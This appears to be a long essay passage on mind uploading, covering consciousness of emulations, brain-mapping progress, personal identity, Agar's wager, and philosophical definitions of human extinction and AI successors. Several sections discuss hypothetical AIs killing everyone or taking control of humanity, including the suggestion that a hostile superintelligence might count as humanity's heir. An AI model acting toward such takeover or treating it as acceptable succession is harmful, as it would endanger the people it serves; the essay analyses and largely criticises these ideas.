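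Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But they also walk into furniture, and the damage explains their mistake. Chalmers's patient would make an equally large mistake with every part of the brain's machinery working. That seems unlikely, but this is a judgement about plausibility that nobody knows how to test.

John Searle, the best-known defender of the view that consciousness is biological, had a different reason for doubting computers. He imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that came in. Chinese speakers outside would think somebody in the room understood them, but Searle would understand nothing, and he thought a computer running a program was in the same position. In his view, brains produce consciousness through their particular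 biology, much as stomachs digest food, and a simulated stomach digests nothing. Kurzweil replied in *The New York Review of Books* that this "biology-centric view" would probably go the way of other human-centred beliefs. That is more a prediction than an argument, since digestion does need the right chemistry. Chalmers has a better reply, which is that nobody can explain how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, so our ignorance gives us no reason to favour neurons.

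Another objection is that an artificial brain could be conscious, but only on the right hardware. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another. In an ordinary computer, a limited number of processors take turns simulating the neurons and store the results in memory. These physical interactions are very different from those in a brain, so the theory implies that even a perfect emulation running on one would experience almost nothing. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports a similar view, that an emulation might need "neuromorphic" hardware, whose physical parts interact as neurons do.

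This objection shows that the gradual-replacement argument covers two different operations. Chalmers allows the new parts to be either chips that sit where the neurons sat or processes on a distant computer that exchange signals with the brain by radio. Someone who accepts Tononi's theory can agree that a brain full of well-connected chips would be conscious but deny that the distant computer would be. They then have to accept that experience could fade away with no change in behaviour, which Chalmers finds unbelievable. If they are right, whether an upload feels anything could depend on the hardware it runs on.

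### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

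The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. To the question "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?", the median answer was 73 per cent. The medians for particular dates were 4.5 per cent by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants also considered which kinds of system could have experiences, and which kind would get there first:

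| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems, such as chatbots | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody will ever create one | – | 20% |

Participants were most confident about brain emulations but expected AIs built from scratch to arrive first. Several thought brain emulation was far off and pointed out that big projects had already failed to deliver it.

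The sample probably leans towards believers, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, because they recruited partly through research groups on digital minds and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The median for 2040 was about 50 per cent among researchers on digital minds, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Philosophers of mind in general are less united than the 90 per cent figure suggests. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, 36 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. This was more than for any rival view, but well short of half. Caviola and Saad did not ask their 67 respondents whether an upload would be the same person as the original.

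Some forecasts of digital minds do not depend on whether the minds are conscious. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts any AI that displays enough of certain visible traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. That may be a good guide to how many machines people will be tempted to treat as persons, but none of those machines might be conscious.

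### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why a chatbot trained on someone's letters is not an upload, though people sometimes describe it as one. The report calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the causes inside the system. A language model trained on a diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

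An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring and a record of how its cells behave. Researchers make the map after death, by slicing the brain very thinly and photographing each slice, but they have to record the behaviour while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far each had got by late 2025:

| Animal | Wiring mapped in full detail | Activity recorded cell by cell |
|---|---|---|
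| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems | About half the neurons at once |
| Fruit fly | A complete female brain; a complete male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients |

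Mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At that price, a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would still cost more than $8 trillion to map, and the images would fill at least two trillion gigabytes. These costs could fall a long way. Recording may be harder, because it requires a living brain, which researchers can't slice up and photograph over years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will map large brains long before they can record every cell, and will have to infer how the cells behave from their structure. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, or which details matter. An emulation might need to include chemical signals, the cells that support neurons, or even the rest of the body. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles has long stressed the body's importance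 to the mind.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), who heads the company, wrote that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". The model used the brain's wiring diagram, the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. The virtual fly walked and groomed itself.

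According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Kenneth Hayworth said he had privately advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed criteria of success. The critics have a strong case. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, the connections in the model never change, so the fly cannot form a memory. Zanichelli and colleagues had listed changing connections among the minimum requirements for an emulation. Walking and grooming also do not show that a particular fly survived, because every healthy fly does both. To show survival, Eon would have needed to teach the fly something before taking its brain apart, and then find that the virtual fly knew it.

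Work on human brains is at a much earlier stage. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and reported doubts about whether it was feasible or useful. A model trained to predict brain activity would be a simulation, which might help doctors a great deal without anyone being uploaded.

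People who pay to have their brains preserved are betting that the structure alone will be enough. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strength. Participants also estimated the probability that a brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median does not represent a shared opinion. For a complete emulation that behaved as the original animal would, the median was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the living brain. The median participant gave even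 odds that somebody would emulate a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists whom the researchers contacted replied, and people who find the topic silly may have dropped out. Doctors were more doubtful. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2026) reports a survey of 334 doctors about an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with the brain's structure intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance that enough memory and personality would remain to make revival possible, "even in the distant future". Both surveys were about information, but even if a brain kept all of it and an emulation recovered it, the dead person might never wake up.

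### Would the upload be you?

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On psychological theories, a person survives through psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link you to yourself as a child. On biological theories, a person survives as long as their organism, or at least their brain, stays alive. On further-fact theories, being the same person is a fact beyond body and psychology, such as having the same soul.

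Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Of the respondents, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Those who held psychological views favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while those who held biological views favoured death by 70 per cent to 12. They might have been more pessimistic about uploading, which, unlike the teletransporter, does not produce a living human body.

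The theories give different answers on four kinds of uploading, even if every upload is conscious:

| Case | Psychological | Biological | Further fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan that destroys the brain | You survive, if a scanner is an acceptable way to pass on memories | You die | Nobody could tell |
| Scan that leaves the brain intact | You have two equally good successors, so the theory needs a tie-breaker | You stay in your body and the upload is someone else | Presumably you stay where you were |
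| Replacement of 1% of the brain a month | You survive | You die at some point before the end | Nobody could tell |
| Brain destroyed, two uploads made | You cannot be both, and neither has a better claim | You die | You might be one of them, with no way to tell which |

Chalmers thinks there are good arguments on both sides. In his case for pessimism, he imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave keeps Dave's house, marriage and bank account, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. On this view, an upload that destroys the brain kills Dave and leaves a copy behind.

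An optimist can answer that a person survives as whoever is their closest continuation. BioDave is closer to Dave than DigiDave is, but once BioDave is gone, DigiDave becomes the closest. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on whether a technician in another room destroyed the brain, which makes no difference to anything inside DigiDave. The optimist could instead say that both of them are Dave. But then they would have to be the same person, and one person can't be drunk in Paris and sober in a data centre at the same time.

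Chalmers's case for optimism uses gradual replacement again, this time to argue that the person survives. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If no single month's operation turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of his biological brain is left. Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when it takes years, he should survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. The limiting case is a scan that replaces the whole brain at once. If the difference between a few seconds and an instant cannot determine whether he survives, Dave survives that too.

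Arguments of this form can go wrong. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. A pessimist can likewise say that Dave dies by degrees. Chalmers replies that our brains replace most of their matter over the years anyway, so the same reasoning might show that we are all dying by degrees. That is a good reply about matter, but a biological theorist cares about life. Ordinary replacement keeps the brain alive, whereas Dave's operation leaves no living brain.

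The step from slow to instant replacement looks weaker. When the change is gradual, the old and new parts work together at every stage, and each state of Dave's brain directly causes the next. In a scan, a machine reads one brain and another machine builds a model of it. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* appeals to this kind of direct causal link between a thing's earlier and later states, which philosophers call immanent causation, to defend gradual uploading alone. Chalmers also thinks that a pessimist's best hope of resisting the argument lies in the stages between slow and instant replacement. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive scanning but would hesitate to undergo it.

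He gives particular weight to an unbroken stream of consciousness, which a gradual operation could preserve. But survival does not seem to require one. During some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the electrical activity of the brain stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that this does no major harm to their long-term memory or personality. Hardly anybody thinks that these patients died and new people woke up. So the gap in experience during a scan is not by itself a reason to call the scan death. However, these patients keep their original brains, which an uploaded person would not.

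### Parfit and Schneider

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people in Dave's position were worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a new body, assuming that either half could carry his whole psychology. If only one half survived, he would wake up in that body, just as people have survived losing much of their brain. If both halves survived, he could not be both people, because they would be two people and he is one, and there would be no reason to say he was one rather than the other. He would therefore be neither, and strictly speaking he would no longer exist.

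But his relation to each of the two people is just as good as it would have been to a single survivor if one half had failed, and a second success can hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about psychological continuity and connectedness, and that numerical identity matters only because it usually accompanies them. Chalmers applies this idea to uploading, which Parfit did not discuss. Dave could survive, in the sense that matters, as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to both.

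If Parfit is right, destructive uploading could be about as good as going to sleep and waking up. But his argument rests partly on a lower view of ordinary survival, which he thought never involved the deep fact that most people believe in. He found this liberating, but other people may find that it takes away what they wanted uploading to give them.

Parfit's view also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose that technicians scan Dave without hurting him and, an hour later, offer BioDave a painless death because his digital copy, DigiDave, is doing well. Few people in his place would accept, though the offer differs from destructive uploading only in the hour's delay. A follower of Parfit can say that BioDave would lose only an hour, much as patients do when a sedative stops them from forming memories, and that his fear is mistaken. That may be right, but anyone who would share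 his fear has a reason to refuse destructive uploading too.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the terror is justified. In *Artificial You* (2019), she attacks Moravec's view that a person is a pattern, which she calls patternism. She objects that a person, unlike a pattern, cannot exist in many places at once. She adds that people, like other physical things, move through space along a continuous path, whereas uploading would require your mind to leave your skull as a data file and turn up in a computer that might be on another continent. She argues that the upload would be a duplicate. Unlike Chalmers, she doesn't think gradual uploading avoids these difficulties.

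A patternist could object that the path shouldn't matter, since a novel sent by email is still the same novel. Schneider would reply that a novel, like a program or an equation, is an abstract thing that can have many copies, while a person is one particular physical thing. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the claim that you are a pattern. It is less of a problem for Parfit, who never said that the duplicate would be you.

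Some transhumanists agree with Schneider. According to The New Atlantis, Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher at Millsaps College, argues that uploading will not work. He thinks people who speak of "transferring" a mind have unknowingly gone back to believing in a soul that can move from one container to another.

### Agar's wager

If philosophers can't settle whether an upload survives, someone who has the chance to upload will have to decide without knowing. Agar argues that they should refuse. He calls his argument Searle's wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if you doubt that he exists. Searle held that computers can't be conscious. If you upload and he is wrong, you gain an enormously enhanced life, but if he is right, you die and a machine that feels nothing takes your place. If you stay biological, you live either way, probably with some enhancements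 that leave your brain intact.

Agar doesn't put values on the outcomes of the wager, but a simple formula shows how it works. B is the value of your life if you stay biological, U is its value after a successful upload, and p is the chance of success. If a failed upload, which is death, counts as zero, uploading has an expected value of p × U. It is therefore the better bet only if p is greater than B divided by U.

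| Value of staying biological (B) | Value of successful uploading (U) | Chance of success needed | Better bet if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | Over 83% | Stay |
| 100 | 1,000 | Over 10% | Upload |
| 10 | 120 | Over 8% | Upload |
| 100 | 90 | No chance is high enough | Stay |

Uploading succeeds only if the upload is conscious and is the same person as the original. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the upload would be conscious, and 60 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be them, should put p at 54 per cent, before allowing for mistakes by the technicians. That is much too low to justify uploading if U is 120, but more than high enough if U is 1,000.

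The dispute therefore depends mainly on how much better successful uploading would be than the best life available without it. Agar suggests that even a person who is 80 per cent confident that computers can think should refuse. At those odds, his conclusion holds only if U is below 125, meaning that successful uploading would make life less than a quarter better. He says that smaller doubts would also justify refusing, but with a 5 per cent doubt U would have to be below about 105. Arguments about consciousness and identity matter less, because raising p from 60 to 90 per cent would change the decision only for someone who put U between about 111 and 167.

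Agar argues that U is not far above B. Almost nobody would swap a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what people want. He thinks enhancement is similar. People who keep their brains may be able to live much longer, avoid disease and learn languages easily, and they have few definite wishes that only a vastly greater intelligence could satisfy. U might even be lower than B, because a mind that had changed so much might stop caring about many things the person now values. A parent, for example, would be appalled to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children.

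He also expects B to be high by the time anyone can upload, because he thinks medicine will find it easier to stop ageing than to copy a brain. He accepts that this forecast could be wrong. If uploading came first, the people considering it might include many with terminal cancer, and he agrees that uploading could be rational for them.

Neil Levy replied in *Searle's wager* that we cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might entail death, because too many actions would break it. He also thought the risk was probably lower than Agar supposed. His objection to the rule is fair against some of what Agar writes, such as the claim that it is irrational to upload if you are "not certain" that Kurzweil is right. People drive to dinner without being certain that they will survive the trip. But Agar says elsewhere that the probabilities matter, and a wager based on probabilities and values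 is no less reasonable than any other decision about a risky operation.

A transhumanist can accept Agar's method and dispute the values he assigns. Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to think thousands or millions of times faster than ours, and someone who wants that will set U far above 125. An upload could also keep backups, whereas biological people would still die in accidents even if they stopped ageing. But a backup is useful only to someone who thinks that restoring it would bring the same person back. A person who insisted on gradual uploading because they distrusted copies would have to rely on a copy after the first accident. A very large U is also hard to defend, because it would justify uploading at odds that few people would accept for any operation, whatever it promised. If U were a million, a one in ten thousand chance of survival would be enough.

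Another transhumanist reply is that it is fundamentally confused to ask for the probability that you will "really go on" after uploading. A commenter made this point in a LessWrong thread about Agar's paper, also headed *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Parfit would have had some sympathy with this view. If survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, then once we know all of those, there may be nothing more to find out about whether someone survives. But we would still be uncertain about consciousness, and Agar based his wager on that uncertainty.

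Agar is not convinced by gradual replacement either. He accepts replacing outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but thinks people should stop well before the replacement circuits become the main seat of the mind. He doubts that patients could detect the loss of their own consciousness, so going slowly would not help them notice when they had gone too far.

The wager is weakest for people who are about to die. The philosopher John Danaher wrote in IEET's *Can we upload our minds?* that he would not bet on surviving an upload, but that if he were going to die anyway he would have nothing to lose. That is true only if nothing worse than death can happen. The LessWrong thread also raised the possibility that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture every copy. That would be much worse than death, and the more confident someone is that the upload would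 be them, the more reason they have to fear it.

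## When humanity counts as continuing and when it counts as extinct

Suppose that everybody alive is uploaded in the same year, and that uploading works as well as its supporters hope. Eight billion people wake up in computers, remember their lives and carry on with them. If the optimists about personal identity are right that a person survives uploading, nobody has died. The species is still extinct, because no member of *Homo sapiens* is left.

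Humanity can also survive the deaths of its members, as it does whenever it outlives a generation. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to a forest, which outlasts every tree in it as long as new ones keep growing. So even if uploading kills people, it might not end humanity, because the uploads could be humanity's next generation. And someone sure of surviving as an upload could still mourn the loss of the species.

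Finneron-Burns doubts that humanity is just the living members of the species. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. She then imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. The species exists in all three cases, but she thinks most people would feel that humanity was over. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity would also end if uploads or AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

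Her definition conflates whether humanity exists with whether it is doing well. If a cure for the virus were found after fifty years, people would start to read and argue again. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state than that it had come back from extinction. But she is right that people who want humanity to last usually want more than the survival of human bodies.

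### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes the end of the species from the loss of what mattered about it. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when our species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when we leave successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including an AI that killed everyone.

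| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited posthumans appear, and the last ordinary humans die out | Yes | No | No, on most transhumanists' view |
| Humans dwindle away, and conscious machines take over | Yes | No | Depends on what else successors ought to have |
| Humans dwindle away, and machines that feel nothing take over | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |
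| An AI kills everyone for their atoms and makes paperclips for ever | Yes | No | Yes |
| An asteroid kills everyone, and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | No, because there are no successors |

A biologist could in principle check whether terminal extinction had happened, but judging whether normative extinction had happened would require first deciding what successors ought to be like. Finneron-Burns would count a society of happy uploads as normative extinction because uploads have no human bodies, while many transhumanists would call the same society a triumph.

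Other writing uses these words differently. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses "terminal extinction" for a kind that requires that we leave no successors, so it is the same as final extinction here. It calls the change of *Homo sapiens* into a new posthuman species "phyletic extinction". None of the three kinds covers the virus that destroys reason, because the species is still alive.

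Torres uses the distinctions to accuse many transhumanists who warn about extinction of not minding terminal extinction and fearing only the other two kinds. Their writing contains some evidence for this. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Nick Bostrom, whose work made the risk of extinction an academic subject, wrote that our species changing itself into another one need not be a catastrophe. But both were writing about a species that changes, and neither remark implies that killing the people who had not changed would be acceptable. Torres grants elsewhere that almost everybody, including most people who favour extinction, thinks killing everyone would be bad.

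Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, which is a process, from Being Extinct, which is the state that follows. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way. Others think the empty future is a further loss, and often a much greater one. Torres belongs, with some qualifications, to the first group. In the world where everyone uploads, if they all chose it freely and all survived, Going Extinct would have harmed nobody, and Torres could not object that the species ought to have continued. Someone who thinks the absence of future humans is a loss in itself could still make that objection.

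### What definitions of existential risk leave out

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's best-known definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and does not mention humans. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, noted that Bostrom defined the term in more than one way, but others adopted this version.

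An AI that killed every human being would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres concludes that, if "humanity" means what Bostrom says, such an AI would not have caused human extinction. That is correct, but it covers only the first half of the definition. An AI that did nothing except make paperclips would meet the second half, because it would have ruined the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A later version of the definition makes this clearer by specifying potential for "future desirable development". Bostrom can therefore call the paperclip future an existential catastrophe, but he cannot, on this definition alone, say the same of a future in which admirable AIs have outlived us.

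Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but he adds that if we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying he did not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, or even creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. He wrote about humans because they are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons.

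In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves gives two reasons not to define an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. First, the species must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so what people fear is that it will die out early. Second, she thinks it would be no cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved until biologists classed them as another species. She prefers to speak of the permanent loss of a large part of humanity's expected value. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "existential risk" to mean the risk that humanity does not survive, and they count near-extinction and the loss of our autonomy as failing to survive.

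| Definition | If a paperclip-making AI outlives us | If conscious, flourishing AIs outlive us |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Catastrophe, but not extinction | No catastrophe |
| Ord: humanity's potential | Catastrophe | None, if they are moral agents whom we brought about |
| Greaves: humanity's expected value | Catastrophe | Depends on whether their lives count towards humanity's value |
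| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne: humanity's survival | Catastrophe | Depends on whether they are part of humanity |

The last definition is also the only one under which people losing their autonomy to machines that treat them well is a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom and Ord would count this kind of control succession as a catastrophe only if it wasted the potential they have in mind.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what the words refer to. That is too strong, because anyone who signs such a statement at least opposes an AI that kills everyone and then does nothing worthwhile, which was the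 danger under discussion. But the signatories could still disagree completely about a world of happy digital minds with no people in it.

### Whether an AI could be one of us

A definition that includes our successors needs a rule for who can count as one. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, looks for this rule in theories of what we are. He assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. It is hard to find a meaning of "us" that includes our distant descendants but excludes the AIs that might kill us.

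He suggests that philosophers who worry about AI may be relying on a property he calls H. A being has H if it belongs to *Homo sapiens*, or if it is another kind of biological organism that is properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation includes ancestry and can also include traits, such as the ability to enjoy and develop our culture. He imagines environmental damage forcing our descendants to change into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and improves our technology. These descendants would have H, and he suspects that at least some people in the debate would not say we had gone extinct.

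H is a problem for transhumanists because an upload is not an organism. Anyone who believes they could survive as an upload therefore believes they could survive without H, and has to give up either that belief or a definition of humanity based on H.

It is also a problem for animalists, who hold that each of us is a living human organism. Sauchelli imagines that the air becomes so bad that people must gradually replace everything below the upper brain with artificial parts, and that they later decide to return to biological bodies. An animalist who relies on H has to say that we went extinct in the meantime, since too little of each organism continued. Sauchelli suspects that many people worried about existential risk would disagree.

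The rival view is that we are minds, and this makes room for some AIs. Sauchelli's results depend on which theory of the mind goes with it:

| What we are | Could an AI be one of us? |
|---|---|
| Human organisms, or organisms with H | No, unless it is a biological organism of the right kind |
| Minds that need living tissue to be conscious | Only an AI with suitable living tissue |
| Minds that could run on anything with the right organisation | Yes, if it has the kind of mental life that makes us what we are |

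If the view in the last row is right, superintelligent AIs might be "some of us", only far more gifted. On this view, if a disease killed every biological human and such AIs had tried and failed to prevent it, the AIs' survival would be better for us, not just for the universe, than a world with nobody left. Sauchelli does not defend this conclusion. He doubts present AIs are some of us, because he isn't convinced digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that an AI might still deserve moral consideration, as many animals do, without being part of humanity.

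The argument shows that an AI could be the same kind of thing as we are, but two beings can be of the same kind without being connected in any way. If the right sort of mind is enough, then any conscious aliens in another galaxy are already some of us, and would remain so if they came here and killed everyone. The kind of psychological theory discussed in the previous section avoids this problem for individuals because it requires memories and intentions to pass from one stage of a person to the next. Sauchelli's AIs would need some similar connection with humanity, which having a mind does not supply.

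### Successors that keep part of what we valued

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, describe how people might build such a connection on purpose. They imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change, that will make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. People would use the time left to create "heirs", which would be humanoid robots run by AI.

Some of these robots would each succeed a particular person. The robot would observe the person, take in many of their memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and learn their character from their past behaviour. The idea is modelled on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother prepares a robot to take the place of her seriously ill daughter. The other robots would learn about the world and about typical human experiences. In a reply to a critic, Lavazza and Vilaça stress that none of this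 is uploading, because they want to give an AI human dispositions and as much knowledge as possible without copying a brain.

They think sentient beings are the main source of value in the universe, and admit that these robots might feel nothing. They still think the robots would save part of what extinction would otherwise destroy, for two reasons. The robots might treat one another well, and even make sacrifices, without moral motives in the ordinary sense. They might also restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of surviving creatures until something like human beings existed again.

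The second reason is better than the first. A kind act matters mostly because of what it does for someone, and no one can benefit among machines that feel nothing. A robot that could bring back sentient life would be valuable, but as the caretaker of an inheritance whose heirs would be the creatures it brought back.

The robots would also be an edited version of us. Lavazza and Vilaça want an algorithm to select the robots' shared traits, favouring reason and an aversion to harming others, and they hope for a society like ours without its present flaws. These corrections may be sensible, but each one would make the robots less like the people they succeed. Someone would also have to decide whom to copy, since building billions of robots would probably be impossible.

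Their most surprising suggestion is that a hostile superintelligence that kills everybody might count as humanity's "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it and it would contain much of what people had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and then had descendants both good and bad. This view counts too much as inheritance. An AI that knew every line of Shakespeare but used them only to manipulate people would hardly be carrying on our culture.

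### What makes an heir

At least five things might make a being our heir: biological descent from humans, origin in human actions, shared memories and culture, shared values, and an upbringing in our society. Human children usually have all five. In each of the following cases, a being has some but not others. In the fourth, engineers develop an AI in a simulated world that contains no human writing, and the AI comes to care about honesty, kindness and knowledge much as good people do.

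| Case | Biological descent | Origin in what humans did | Our memories and culture | Our values | Upbringing among us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited descendants | Yes | Yes | Culture | Probably | Yes |
| A society of uploads | No | Yes | Both | Yes, at first | Yes, before uploading |
| An AI trained on human text | No | Yes | Culture, but no memories of its own life among us | Only if training succeeds | Only if it lives among people afterwards |
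| An AI with humane values and no human past | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An alien civilisation with our values | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Biological descent is the easiest of these criteria to check, and under it only the gene-edited descendants would continue humanity. But it would include them even if their parents had edited out language and reason, and exclude uploads who remember their grandmothers. Families don't require descent, since an adopted child can inherit a family's name, stories and property without its genes. However, an adopted child is already human, so adoption doesn't show that a machine could join humanity in the same way.

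A human origin is not enough to make something a continuation of humanity, since the paperclip AI and every rubbish dump have one. It may still be necessary. The aliens have our values, and if we died out we might be glad to know that they existed. But they would exist in just the same way if humans had never evolved, so their lives cannot continue humanity, however good they are.

The AI with no human past differs from the aliens only in that we made it, and how much that matters depends on why its values match ours. If its designers held those values and worked to pass them on, the AI continues something of theirs, but if the match was luck, they only built the AI. Ord's rule about moral agents we give rise to would include the AI either way, which seems too broad in the second case.

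Moravec relied on culture when he called robots our children, and culture is also the best case for saying that an AI trained on human text would continue humanity. Such an AI learned human ideas from what people wrote, rather than arriving at them by chance. But a library holds the same writing, and its survival would not mean that humanity had survived. Sauchelli's phrase "cultural successor" sets a better test, since it requires a being that can appreciate our culture and develop it. A text-trained AI would pass by writing new songs because it cared about them, if it can care about anything, but not by merely storing songs as data.

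An upbringing among humans adds something that training on text does not, because parents and teachers respond to a particular child, who answers back, and both sides change. If a human family on Earth adopted an alien infant, she would have no human ancestry or origin, but by the time she was twenty most people who knew her would think of her as one of us, far more than they would an alien stranger with the same opinions. An AI might have something similar if it entered human society slowly, dealt with particular people and accepted correction from them. A few months of training in a data centre before it took charge would not provide this.

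No single test gives a believable answer in all five cases. It works better to combine tests and say that an heir should have a culture and values that came from ours, through people or other heirs who passed them on. The gene-edited descendants and the uploads meet this condition. The AI trained on human text might meet it, depending on whether it has values and whether its training passed on ours. The AI with no human past meets at most half of the condition, and the aliens fail it.

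Moravec describes a future in which machines carry on our culture while we fade away. Even if the machines were perfect heirs, this could still be the end of humanity, just as a father is still dead however faithfully his son runs the farm.

### Would distant descendants be any closer to us?

Supporters of AI successors can reply that ordinary descendants will fade away from us too. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, a paper on ethics for a world shared with AIs, writes that beings a million years from now will be alien to us psychologically, culturally and perhaps physically. That claim can support an argument for AI successors, although Hendrycks does not use it for one:

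1. In a million years, our biological descendants will be as foreign to us as AIs would be.
2. We would still say that humanity had continued in them.
3. So a successor can be as foreign as that and still continue humanity.
4. So the strangeness of AIs is no reason to deny that they would continue humanity.

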